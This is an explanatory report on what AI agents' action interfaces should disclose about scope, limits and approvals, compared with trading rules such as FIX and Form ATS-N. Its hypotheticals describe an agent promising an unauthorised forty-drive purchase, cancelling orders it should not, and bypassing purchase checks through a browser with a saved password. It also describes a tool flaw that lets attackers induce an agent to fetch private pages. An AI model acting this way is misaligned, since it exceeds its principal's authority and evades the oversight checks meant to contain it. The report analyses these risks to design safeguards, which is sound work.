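# What an AI agent's action interface should disclose to operators and counterparties

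## What an action interface is and who depends on it

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through software with little step-by-step direction. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model's output calls for them. A tool might search a catalogue, send an email or pay an invoice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents act on the world as well as on a user's screen, and from ordinary programs because agents can work from instructions that leave much unspecified.

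An agent's action interface is everything through which its decisions take effect: its tools, the channels on which it can send messages, and the checks that people or software apply to both. There is much less agreement about which facts about the interface should be disclosed in advance, and to whom, for AI agents than for financial exchanges, which have long published the rules for the order messages that trading firms send them.

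A small firm might use an agent to buy computer parts. The agent may spend at most $2,000 per order and $10,000 per month, place up to 12 orders an hour, and email suppliers. A supplier who gets one of those emails doesn't know any of these limits. The firm's owner may know them all but not whether software enforces them or they are only stated in the agent's instructions.

The firm here is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator deploys and configures the agent, and may be the firm itself or a software vendor that rents the agent to the firm. The supplier is the counterparty, a term for any person, firm or other agent that the agent deals with on the principal's behalf.

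A growing share of AI agents seem to change things rather than only look them up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated their use from downloads. Over that period, the share of use that went to tools for direct action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads are a rough proxy because Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded. About 90% of the downloads were for software development, so purchasing agents are not yet typical.

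### The Model Context Protocol

Stein's catalogue covers tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the predominant standard by which developers give tools to agents. Before MCP, developers had to build a separate connector for each data source they wanted a model to use. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single open standard to replace those connectors. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced that Anthropic was giving the standard to a fund that it, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded under the Linux Foundation. The main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

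The Model Context Protocol divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that coordinates the model. It contains the clients, each of which talks to exactly one server, and a server is a program that offers tools. According to the protocol's description of this architecture, the host enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it restricts what a server can check. A server that places orders can check an order against a set limit, but not against what the owner asked for, because it doesn't receive the owner's request.

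In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), the client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns a name, a description and an input schema for each. The schema defines the fields a call must contain and the kind of value each field takes. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result, which goes back to the model.

### One purchase, from instruction to effect

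Suppose the owner types, "Order six solid-state drives for the file server by Friday, and don't overpay." This is the mandate, the principal's instruction to the agent, including any limits. "Don't overpay" is a limit of a kind, though it would be hard to enforce in software. At this point somebody could already declare the first fact, which is what the firm has authorised and on whose behalf the agent will act.

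The agent's software then assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. It contains the owner's request, the list of tools and some standing instructions, perhaps including "never spend more than $2,000 on an order". The operator could declare the tool list and the standing instructions at this stage, when either one can affect the purchase only through what the model does with it.

The model's output may include a request to use a tool named `place_order`, with a part number, a quantity of 6 and a unit price of $140, along with an explanation that the second supplier is cheaper and has stock. Nothing has been ordered yet. The order is a typed action, meaning an action given as named fields with permitted values. Somebody could declare its form, which consists of the fields, their units and the values they can take.

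*AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean example of a typed interface. It used language models to choose routes and departure times for 11,793 simulated travellers. The interface fixes the allowed values, their units, what each action applies to and when it takes effect. A traveller can leave up to 90 minutes earlier or 30 minutes later, in steps of 15, and can choose among at most four routes. The platform validates each decision before accepting it and stores the model's explanation separately from the fields that the simulator executes. In the run that combined travellers with a road-pricing manager, all 1,179,300 finalised decisions satisfied the constraints. This result comes from one run of a simulation with a closed set of options, so it is not evidence about agents that can also write free text.

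The purchasing agent can write anything in an email. Email is a free-text action, which means its content is natural language. The email tool may well have typed fields for the address and subject line, but any commitment would be in the body. If the agent writes to a supplier "we'll take forty at that price", a check on the order tool won't catch it, because the agent didn't use that tool.

After the client sends the call, the firm's software compares $840 with the per-order limit and the month's running total, and counts the orders placed in the past hour. The host may also show the call to the owner and wait for a response. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the server can pause a call to request a confirmation or a missing detail, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The operator could declare which checks exist, who can approve an order, and what happens to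 an order that fails a check.

Finally, the order reaches the supplier. The tool may report success once the supplier has received the order, even if the drives turn out to be out of stock. Xiao and colleagues keep separate records of the accepted action, its application and its outcome for much the same reason, because a simulated traveller who chose to leave at eight may leave later if an earlier trip overruns. At this stage, the interface should declare what a report of success covers.

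The facts along this path fall under a few terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The set of actions an agent can take and the things it can take them on | Ordering computer parts; emailing suppliers |
| Size limit | A bound on the amount, number, rate or total effect of actions | $2,000 an order, $10,000 a month, 12 orders an hour |
| Execution rule | A rule that fixes how a decision becomes an effect: timing, price, approval, retry, cancellation, precedence | Whether the owner must approve an order before it goes out |
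| Hard limit | A limit that software outside the model enforces and that the model's output cannot exceed | The purchasing software rejects an order for $2,001 |
| Soft limit | A limit that reaches the model as an instruction and holds only as far as the model follows it | The sentence about $2,000 in the prompt |

The same $2,000 can be a hard limit, a soft limit or both at once, and the bare number does not reveal which.

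### Declaration, enforcement and log

A declaration is an advance statement, readable by people or machines, of what an agent can do and under what rules. Enforcement is whatever prevents an action that breaks the rules, and a log is a record of what happened. Each can exist without the other two, though people often confuse them, perhaps because a well-built system has all three.

Suppose the firm announces on its website that its agent never orders above $2,000, but no software checks orders against that limit and nobody keeps a record. The limit is then only a declaration. An order for $2,600 would go through, and a month later the firm could not show whether its agent had stayed within the limit.

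Now suppose the purchasing software rejects every order above $2,000, but the prompt, the tool description and the website don't mention this limit, and nobody stores the rejections. The limit protects the money, but the agent may still spend an afternoon negotiating for a $2,300 workstation it can't buy, while the supplier waits for an order that won't come.

If the firm has only a log, its software stores every order, but the firm has neither stated nor enforced a limit. The owner opens the log on the first of the month and finds orders for $14,000 of parts.

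The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides for declaration, enforcement and logs. The tool definition is the declaration. Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit how often clients call a tool, but clients only "should" log tool use for audit. The tool definition has no dedicated field for the rate limit that servers must enforce. The firm's limit of 12 orders an hour could appear in the tool's description; otherwise the agent would learn of it only by exceeding it.

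A "must" in a specification only declares what a conforming server does, and it prevents nothing on a server that does not conform. Clients must therefore treat tool annotations (labels that describe a tool's behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Declarations also go out of date. A server's list of tools may change over time and may differ with the credentials that a request carries. A server can announce a change, but the announcement goes to clients that have subscribed to it. A description of the agent copied from the tool list could therefore be wrong a day later.

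A recent change at Google combines enforcement and logging for email. In November 2026 Google announced that agents must connect to Workspace, its suite of email, documents and calendars, through Google's own MCP servers or a command-line tool. Technical enforcement begins on 1 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google's explanation that the older interfaces served "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An OAuth token is a digital key that a user grants to an application. Once an agent holds the key, having it no longer shows that a person wanted a particular email sent.

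The new rules therefore apply the check to the action itself. According to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), an outside agent can still draft emails automatically, but a message to someone outside the company waits for the user's approval, under policies set by the firm's administrators. An audit log records both the agent's action and the approval. If the parts-buying agent ran on Gmail under such a policy, every message to a supplier would wait for a person's approval. The measures in both accounts serve the firm and its administrators, and include no notice to the supplier of who approved the message or on what authority it was sent.

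### What each party needs a declaration for

The operator needs a description of the action interface, first of all, to configure the agent. If the purchasing software already enforces the $2,000 ceiling, the sentence in the prompt only saves the agent some wasted effort. If it does not, that sentence is the only barrier. A list of tools doesn't show whether the software enforces the ceiling. It also doesn't show how autonomous the agent is, which Stein points out depends on how someone has configured the system and not on which tools it has. The same coding agent can run through many steps from a single prompt or stop for permission along the way, depending on its settings.

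Supervisors also need a declaration, because a log is hard to interpret without one. Twelve orders in an hour might be a busy morning or a fault, and the entries alone do not show which. A reviewer who can compare the entries with a stated rule at least knows what to look for.

The operator also has to answer for the agent when something goes wrong. Agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, and responsibility may be spread across the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them. They propose that every agent have at least one human who can answer for what it does. That person will need to know what the agent was able to do as well as what it did.

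A counterparty starts with much less information. Suppose the supplier runs its own MCP server and the firm's agent places orders there. The supplier's server gives the agent its list of tools, their fields and the accepted values. Each request from the agent carries the protocol version, the client's name and its capabilities, meaning the protocol features it supports, such as whether it can pass a question on to its user. The agent's credentials show what the supplier's system will let it do, but nothing in the core protocol shows what the firm has authorised it to spend.

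The supplier needs some of this information to decide whether to deal with the agent at all. Chan and colleagues argue that counterparties will be more willing to deal with an agent if someone has tied it to a legal entity, because recourse is then easier. They compare this to the identity checks that reassure passengers about ride-sharing drivers. They argue by analogy and don't measure the effect, but the argument seems right for a supplier who ships before payment. The tie might reveal only that a real person is responsible, without making the firm's name public, and agent identifiers are one way to carry that information.

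The terms of a deal depend partly on what the agent can do without a person's approval. A supplier selling a $2,300 workstation would like to know whether the agent can accept the quote or a person has to. If the agent can cancel an order without asking anyone, the supplier may want a deposit.

It is harder to determine what counts as agreed. In the earlier email, the agent wrote "we'll take forty at that price". At $140 each, forty drives cost $5,600, nearly three times what the agent may spend on an order. The firm knows the agent had no authority to promise this, but the supplier has only the email and may set aside forty drives because of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a link between an agent and a legal identity could serve, at least as a starting point, as evidence that the agent contracted on behalf of a particular principal. The supplier would then know whom to invoice. Whether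 the firm owes anything for the thirty-four drives it never wanted is a separate question, which depends partly on what the supplier could have known about the agent's limits when the email arrived.

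## What trading venues and their users must tell each other

A parts supplier who gets an order by email has to guess how much the buyer's agent may spend and what happens if the order goes wrong. Firms that trade shares, futures and currencies electronically have to guess much less because they have written down the format of their orders and the rules for handling them. They did so partly because their software could not connect otherwise and partly because regulators require it. A trading venue, meaning any system that brings buyers' and sellers' orders together, publishes some of these rules and gives others only to its clients. Its users declare some information only to the venue or to a regulator.

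### One order in FIX

FIX (Financial Information eXchange) is the standard electronic format for orders. A FIX message is a list of numbered fields and their values. CQG's *New Order Single (MsgType=D)*, a documentation page from a trading-software company, includes a complete sample message that orders 20 shares at no more than 99.795 each. Five of the message's fields specify what the trader wants.

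| Tag and field | Value in the sample | Other values the field can take |
|---|---|---|
| 54, Side | 1 (buy) | 2 (sell); 5 (sell short, where enabled) |
| 38, OrderQty | 20 | Another number of shares |
| 40, OrdType | 2 (limit) | 1 (market); 3 (stop); 4 (stop limit) |
| 44, Price | 99.795 | Another price; a limit order must have one |
| 59, TimeInForce | 0 (day) | 1 (good till cancelled); 3 (immediate or cancel); 4 (fill or kill); 6 (good till a date) |

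A limit order trades only at the stated price or a better one, while a market order trades at the best price available. A stop order becomes active when the market reaches a trigger price. The time in force sets how long an order stays open. An immediate-or-cancel order fills as many shares as it can immediately and cancels the rest, and a fill-or-kill order is canceled unless the whole quantity can be filled immediately.

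The other fields in the sample identify the sender, receiver, account, security and order, and record the time. Because nearly every field has a defined type, the receiving software can reject a side value of 7, or a limit order without a price, without any information about why anyone wants the shares.

The standard still leaves a lot for each venue to decide. *New Order Single Message Fields*, from Cboe, which runs several US stock exchanges, sets out Cboe's own version of the same message. The quantity must be between 1 and 999,999 shares. Cboe rejects a price finer than the stock's minimum increment, so it would reject 99.795 for a stock that trades in whole cents. The code for "good till cancelled" appears in both companies' lists, but Cboe treats such an order as a day order, so a trader who relied on the standard name would wrongly expect the order to still be open the next morning.

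Several of Cboe's execution rules concern what it ignores, and nobody could work them out from a well-formed message. Cboe accepts a market order that includes a price but ignores the price. It also ignores any code it hasn't defined in the field for special handling instructions. It rejects an order that reuses the identifier of a live order, but it doesn't check identifiers against orders that are no longer live. If a firm's software resends a buy order after the first copy has filled, without marking it as a resend, the firm could therefore buy the shares twice.

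The sender also makes declarations. A required field shows whether the firm is trading for a customer or on its own account. A short seller, who sells borrowed shares, uses code 5 to affirm that it can borrow them. Another field can name the firm that will clear the trade, or see it through to payment and delivery. Cboe's specification has one general free-text field, limited to 64 characters, so we can learn little from it about how well such rules would work for an agent that negotiates by email.

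### Rules of engagement and FIX Orchestra

Trading firms describe their own versions of FIX in documents called "rules of engagement". Jim Kaye, executive director of the FIX Trading Community, the industry body behind the standard, recalls that firms used these documents to list what they could and couldn't support, along with any "custom flavours". Reading them took a lot of manual work. A firm that wanted to change something also had to wait while everybody else checked whether the change would break their systems.

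FIX Orchestra is the machine-readable replacement. According to the FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2024), a release candidate for version 1.1, an Orchestra file can describe the structure of each message, the values each field accepts, and the replies a sender can expect under given conditions. It can also describe how outside circumstances, such as the phase of the trading day, affect a message. The file is in XML, a text format that labels each item so software can read it.

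For the order above, the entry for time in force would point to a code set, a finite list of valid values. A venue that didn't support good-till-cancelled orders could leave out code 1. A conditional rule could make the price required when the order type is "limit". Another rule could require each order identifier to be unique within a day, or within a day and market segment. Orchestra also lets a firm define several "scenarios" for one message, because the same message may need different fields or permitted values in different uses.

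Healy's *FIX Orchestra* explains that once two firms each have a file, they can exchange them and use software to find the differences. FIX Trading Community (2023) lists further uses, including generating code and testing another firm's rules of engagement against one's own systems. It has also used Orchestra to model the binary interface of NYSE Pillar, the New York Stock Exchange's trading platform, which is not a FIX interface. Klein's *Rules of Engagement with Orchestra* (2025) presents Orchestra as a standard for the "content and behavior" of any electronic messaging interface. The parts-buying agent's `place_order` tool would probably be fairly easy to describe in Orchestra.

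Orchestra is only a form of declaration. Firms use it mainly when they design or compile software, and they may adopt only the features they find useful. A standard XML checker can confirm that a file follows the Orchestra schema, but not that it describes the exchange correctly. Testing against the live system gives better evidence, but a tester sees mostly the replies to its own orders and may never notice that someone else's order went ahead of one of its own.

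### Two order types that only some traders understood

In January 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled two cases about this kind of omission. Both concerned order types, which the SEC regards as the main way for traders to tell an exchange what they want done, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines EDGA, EDGX Exchanges $14M* (2015).

The first case, announced on 12 January, was against EDGA and EDGX, two stock exchanges formerly owned by Direct Edge. A US exchange must publicly file its rules and any changes to them with the SEC, and it must follow the rules it has filed. According to the SEC (2015) announcement, the two exchanges' rules described a single process called "price sliding". But the exchanges offered three variations, including one called Hide Not Slide, as the National Law Review reported.

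Exchanges can use price sliding when US rules don't let them display a bid because it would equal another exchange's offer. ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden* (2015) begins with an example in which the best bid for a stock nationwide is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.01. A trader wants to bid $10.01 on one exchange without buying the shares offered at that price on another. With ordinary sliding, the first exchange moves the bid down to $10.00 and can move it back up if the offer goes away. A Hide Not Slide order, roughly speaking, stays hidden at $10.01. When the offer goes away, the order becomes visible at that price, and it can be ahead of orders that had slid down and are moving back up.

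Place in the queue matters because an exchange fills orders at the same price in order of priority. If two traders asked to buy the same quantity at $10.01 in the same second, the one who knew about the hidden variation would trade first.

As Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's enforcement director, told reporters, the exchanges gave complete information about some order types only to a select group (ThinkAdvisor, 2015). That group included high-frequency trading firms, which use fast automated systems to place very large numbers of orders. According to Hedgeweek, Direct Edge had developed the Hide Not Slide order type at the request of one of the firms and had asked for input on how it should work. The technical specifications available to all members mentioned the order type but were not fully accurate. EDGA and EDGX paid $14 million, then the SEC's largest penalty against a national securities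 exchange, without admitting or denying the findings.

The second case, three days later, concerned a dark pool run by a subsidiary of the Swiss bank UBS. A dark pool is a private trading platform that does not show orders to the public before they trade. The UBS platform offered an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which let some subscribers price orders in steps of less than one cent. SEC (2015) found that UBS pitched it almost exclusively to high-frequency firms and to market makers, who quote prices for both buying and selling. UBS did not properly disclose it to all subscribers.

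Suppose the best bid is $10.00 and orders for 5,000 shares are waiting at that price. Somebody who can bid $10.001 goes ahead of them all for an extra ten cents per hundred shares, and the others may think they are still first in line. SLCG Economic Consulting's summary of the SEC's case against UBS notes that PrimaryPegPlus orders could pre-empt regular orders in this way. The SEC's Rule 612 prohibits UBS from accepting orders priced in such small steps. ThinkAdvisor's *UBS's Dark Pool Was Shady* (2015) quotes the SEC's finding that UBS accepted and ranked hundreds of millions of them between May 2008 and March 2011.

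UBS had also failed to disclose a "natural-only crossing restriction", which worked against the same fast traders by keeping certain orders from trading with those of market makers and high-frequency firms. A market maker could see its orders go unfilled without knowing that some of the orders on the other side were off limits to it, so incomplete disclosure misled the fast traders as well as the other subscribers.

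UBS paid a $12 million penalty, gave up $2,240,702.50 in gains and paid $235,686.14 in interest, a total of just under $14.5 million, according to the case record in NYU's *UBS Securities LLC*. The Associated Press' *UBS unit paying $14.4M to settle SEC charges* (2015) reported that the bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court tested the SEC's account of its conduct.

The traders who lost their place in these queues had no reason to suspect a fault, because they sent valid orders and received valid replies. They didn't know the rule that decides which orders execute first, and their software worked without it. PrimaryPegPlus was also unlawful in itself, so the Direct Edge case is better evidence about disclosure. The SEC's main complaint there was that the exchanges had described their order types badly and told some traders more than others.

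### What a private trading platform must publish

Exchanges file their rules, but the UBS platform was an alternative trading system, which matches orders without registering as an exchange. In 2018 the SEC adopted a detailed public disclosure form, *Form ATS-N*, for alternative trading systems that handle listed US stocks. According to the form's instructions, an operator must file it to keep its exemption from the definition of an exchange.

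For each order type, the operator must explain what priority an order has on arrival, whether it can later get a new time stamp, and how its price may change. This includes any case where an order could "lose execution priority to a later arriving order at the same price". The operator must also explain which time-in-force instructions can be used with the order type, whether traders can combine it with other order types, and which behavior is the default if there is more than one.

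The form has separate items for minimum and maximum order sizes and for the platform's rules for pricing and matching orders. An operator that sorts orders into tiers, for instance by type of participant, must describe the tiers and how they affect who trades with whom. Operators must also explain whether subscribers can choose their counterparties, which would cover a feature like the crossing restriction at UBS. Another part of the form covers whether the operator's own trading desks and affiliates use the platform and whether other subscribers can opt out of trading with them.

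Throughout the form, the operator must state whether the terms are the same for all subscribers, and usually for its own desks as well. If they aren't, it must identify and explain the differences. This is perhaps the form's most useful idea for anyone designing a declaration for AI agents, because an accurate description of the standard terms can still mislead a reader who gets different ones.

A venue operator must file notice of a material change at least 30 calendar days before making it, and must correct a materially inaccurate filing promptly after discovering the error. An AI agent's counterparty usually gets no such notice when the agent's tools change.

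None of this guarantees that the filings are true. The SEC states on the form that it has not judged their accuracy, although it warns that intentional misstatements may be criminal. The filings also take considerable work, which the SEC estimates at an average of 128.4 hours for each initial filing and 9.4 hours for each amendment. A broker can spread that work over many trades, but a small firm with one purchasing agent could hardly justify three weeks of paperwork.

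### What only clients receive

A bank's rules of engagement may be confidential even if they describe only message formats. Pictet's *FIX Connectivity* (2025) sets out how clients of the Swiss bank connect to its external trading interface. Only the client and the provider of the client's portfolio software may have the document, and they may not pass it on. This is reasonable when everyone who connects has already signed a contract, but it would not help a stranger decide whether to deal with Pictet.

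Currency markets rely on disclosure to clients more than stock markets do, because much of the trading is directly between a dealer and its client. The FX Global Code, a voluntary code that central banks and private firms wrote together, covers "last look", in which a dealer quotes a price, receives the client's request to trade, and then has a final chance to reject it. If a bank offers euros at $1.1000 and the price rises to $1.1003 while it is deciding, the bank may reject the request.

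Under the code, the dealer should tell clients whether and how price moves in either direction affect its decision, and how long it typically takes to decide. The direction matters because a dealer that rejects trades when the price has moved against it, but accepts them when the price has moved against the client, has an advantage that the quoted price doesn't show. A message that an AI agent has agreed to a deal might need a similar explanation if a person can still refuse to approve the deal an hour later.

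The committee that maintains the code has also published a standard due-diligence questionnaire for execution algorithms, which split a client's large order into pieces and choose when and where to trade each one. Clients can use it to ask an algorithm's provider about matters such as order routing and risk controls. In the parts-buying example, the client is the principal and the provider is the software vendor that rents out the agent. The seller at the other end of each trade gets none of the answers. A principal can therefore expect to learn a good deal about how its algorithm behaves, with no suggestion that the rest of the market should learn it too.

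### What goes only to the venue or the regulator

CME Group, which runs the main Chicago futures exchanges, requires each electronic order to carry a flag that marks it as manual or automated. The exchange can use the flag in surveillance, but other traders don't see it. The flag has only two values, so it can't distinguish a language model from a short script that updates a price, and it doesn't show how carefully a person looked at an order before clicking.

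A firm's own trading limits are also private, although a public rule requires them. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that have direct access to a market, or give it to their customers, to have controls on orders. These must block orders once a customer has reached a preset credit or capital threshold, and reject orders whose price or size appears to be a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't relax them.

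The European Union regulates automated trading mainly through Article 17 of MiFID II, its directive on financial markets, and detailed rules known as RTS 6. Firms that trade by algorithm must have price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set prices. They must also cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. RTS 6 also requires the system to switch itself off after a strategy has executed a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

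These are hard limits, and the parts-buying firm's limits closely resemble them. Its $2,000 ceiling is a maximum order value, its limit of 12 orders an hour is a message limit, and its limit of $10,000 a month is something like a credit threshold. But neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 requires firms to publish their limits, so a seller on an exchange knows that the buyer's broker must have a ceiling but not what it is.

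The seller usually doesn't need to know the buyer's trading limits. The broker is responsible for the orders it lets through, and in most stock trading a clearing house comes between the two sides and guarantees settlement. If an algorithm buys ten times what its owner wanted, the loss falls on the owner or its broker, and the seller still gets paid. The parts supplier with forty drives set aside has no broker or clearing house to rely on, so it would be a mistake to copy the secrecy of trading limits for purchasing agents without also asking who would pay for the agent's mistakes.

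### The interface and the trader's strategy

These regimes mostly require disclosure of the interface and its limits, not of the trader's strategy. Cboe's reserve orders are an example. A trader can display part of an order and keep the rest hidden. Cboe publishes the mechanism in detail, including that it fills the displayed part first and then replenishes it from the reserve, but it does not publish how much is hidden behind a particular order. If a trader had to reveal that amount, others might trade ahead of the rest of the order.

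Form ATS-N also separates public rules from confidential trading information. The operator must publicly describe its matching rules and how it protects subscribers' confidential trading information.

The one substantial exception is that, under Article 17, a regulator can require a firm to describe to it the nature of the firm's algorithmic trading strategies, along with its trading limits and main risk controls. It seems to me that this weakens the pattern less than it first appears to, since strategies are protected to keep them from competitors, and the regulator does not trade against the firm.

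The AI Disclosures Project's *I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025) describes disclosure as structured communication that lets strangers work together, and counts every networking protocol as a system of disclosures. When a browser requests a web page, for example, the browser and the server exchange facts about formats, languages and permissions, and each can then act without asking anyone else. The essay contrasts this with the warning labels in most proposed AI disclosure laws, which disclose to consumers only that AI was involved.

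FIX supports much of this. A firm can read Cboe's page and write software that trades there, because Cboe has disclosed what its systems accept. The essay also argues that disclosure standards evolve from simple beginnings and that nobody can impose a complete standard from the start. FIX's move from hand-written rules of engagement to Orchestra fits this fairly well.

The Direct Edge case suggests a limit to the argument. Two systems must share a format to exchange anything, so a missing field soon causes an error and somebody fixes it. But an exchange can go years without disclosing the rule that decides whose order goes first, and every message will still go through, so the need to connect creates little pressure to disclose that rule. In US stock markets the pressure came from the SEC, through enforcement and then through a compulsory form. The essay gives a similar example, in which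 American towns could use speed limits to extract fines from unsuspecting drivers until laws in the 1940s required signs wherever the limit changed.

The paper also points out that disclosures need not be public, and might go to trusted intermediaries who reveal them only to people with a right to know. Brokers and regulators already do some of this in trading.

### What financial regulators say about AI agents

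Existing rules cover at least some AI agents. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A language model that made those decisions would meet the definition, and its orders would have to pass the same price collars and value caps as a conventional program's.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, discussed agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The risks it listed included agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the scope and authority their user intended, and chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a person in the loop, and how to restrict what the agent can do. These risks and suggestions mostly concern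 the operator. They would give a firm good reason to write down its agent's scope, but they don't require it to show that scope to a counterparty.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P objects that the board's controls for agents, which include testing, permission manifests, human oversight and accountability after harm, all work before or after an action. He says the board itself accepts that people cannot practically monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. He argues that software should instead check identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability at the moment of execution, much as a cash machine checks an account before paying out.

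His attached proposal to the US standards agency NIST is more specific. The operator would write a manifest of the tools an agent can use, the conditions on their use and the cases that need further approval. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools would compare each request with the agent's credentials and block anything out of scope. It would also block requests if the model, the tools or the settings had changed since somebody approved them, so an out-of-date declaration would stop the agent from acting. The checkpoint would produce a signed receipt for every request, whether allowed or blocked.

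Securities trading already has part of what he wants, since Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 both require checks before an order reaches the market. Those checks cover price, size, credit and repetition. They would not catch an order of ordinary size that the client never wanted, so his checks on consent and authorisation would add something. He reports no trial of the scheme and has patent applications in the same area, so for now it is best read as a design. It depends on someone stating the agent's permitted actions precisely enough for software to check requests against them.

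## Which actions the agent can take

An agent's permitted actions are hard to state precisely, partly because "what the agent can do" has at least four meanings: what the software makes possible, what the operator permits, what the principal intended, or what somebody has told the agent it may do.

Suppose the parts-buying firm's supplier account allows only two open orders at a time. The account already has two: a monitor the owner ordered by hand and some cables the agent ordered yesterday. The owner now asks for six drives by Friday. The agent could make room by cancelling one of the open orders.

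The agent's credentials let it order anything in the catalogue and act on any open order on the account. The firm's written policy lets it order computer parts and cancel orders it placed. The hastily written prompt reads "order parts and manage open orders as needed". The owner wants the drives and also expects the monitor and cables to arrive.

| Action | Does the software make it possible? | Do the agent's instructions cover it? | Does the operator permit it? | Did the owner intend it? |
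|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order an office chair | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cancel the monitor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cancel the cables | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order six drives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four don't always nest this neatly. If the order tool has no field for a delivery date and the owner asks for delivery on Friday, the owner intends something the software can't do.

Strictly speaking, an agent's scope is the set of actions its software makes possible. The policy, the prompt and the owner's wishes don't change that scope unless someone also changes the tools, credentials or checks. This firm's policy permits the agent to cancel only its own orders, but the software also allows it to cancel others. A declaration that the agent "can cancel only its own orders" therefore needs to make clear whether it describes the policy or the software.

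The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook based on workshops and interviews, is mainly about the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. It proposes a written record for each deployment, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. An agent that does several jobs may have several profiles. In the Forum's experience, organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do. The difficulty with authorisation is easy to believe, but the claim that organisations understand what an agent can do seems optimistic, because an operator often learns this from a list of tools.

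### Where a list of tools falls short

A list of tools works about as well as it can for a tool like `get_price`, which takes a part number and returns a price, because a reader can learn nearly everything about it from its name and input schema. The schema matters more than the name. If the tool takes a web address instead of a part number, it may fetch any page its server can reach, including pages inside a private network.

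*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in a server called Markdownify whose description didn't limit which pages it could fetch. The whole description was "Convert a webpage to markdown" (markdown is a simple text format). The code checked little more than that the address wasn't empty, so an attacker could induce the agent to fetch private pages. A developer later restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around the new check.

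A web browser and a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, each take up one line in a list but allow a much wider range of actions. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through a code tool with the right access keys. Removing the dedicated tool leaves the other two routes open. Similarly, if the parts-buying firm removes `place_order` but leaves the agent a browser with a saved password, the agent can still order from the supplier's website. The firm would then have less control despite the shorter list, because the agent would bypass the purchasing software that checks its orders.

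Tools that are safe separately can cause harm when one agent has both. For example, a tool that reads the firm's purchasing records changes nothing, and a tool that emails suppliers can't leak much if the agent knows nothing private. But an agent with both tools can tell a supplier the highest price the firm has ever paid for a drive. The Forum makes a related point that a system of several agents can breach a policy even when every component has passed its own checks.

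Checking combinations of tools takes a lot of work. Stein's catalogue averages about nine tools per server, so an agent connected to three typical servers has about 27 tools and 351 pairs of tools, not counting longer sequences. To save time, a reviewer could mark which tools read private information and which can send information out, then look closely at any agent that has both kinds.

Sub-agents, which work under another agent, add tools that the main agent's list doesn't show. The purchasing agent might have a tool called `arrange_delivery`, which passes the job to a delivery agent that can book couriers and file customs forms. Under the Forum's rule, the delivery agent has only the permissions that both agents hold, because no agent can delegate authority it lacks. If the firm applied this rule to tools, the delivery agent could do nothing, since the purchasing agent has no courier tool.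 The rule works only if the firm applies it to authority and permits the purchasing agent to arrange couriers through another agent. The Forum treats the two agents as a single system for authorisation, and a declaration should probably do the same. Otherwise the delivery agent could file customs forms in the firm's name even though the firm's declaration doesn't mention them.

Finally, the list may change after the declaration. The Forum recommends listing each MCP connection in the profile, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it, and renewing the authorisation after material changes. An operator can find new tools or fields by comparing today's list with last month's, but won't see that a server's owner has rewritten the code behind `place_order` if its name, description and schema stay the same. Agents may also start to write their own tools mid-task. Stein found signs of AI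 assistance in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents build tools as they need them.

### Tools that read and tools that act

Stein's catalogue gives a rough idea of how common each kind of tool is. A language model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account balance. A separate label distinguishes general-purpose tools, such as browsers, from narrow-purpose tools, which work in one constrained setting such as a single company's service.

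To check the model's three-way classification, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Six people checked the second label and agreed with it 72% of the time, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less certain.

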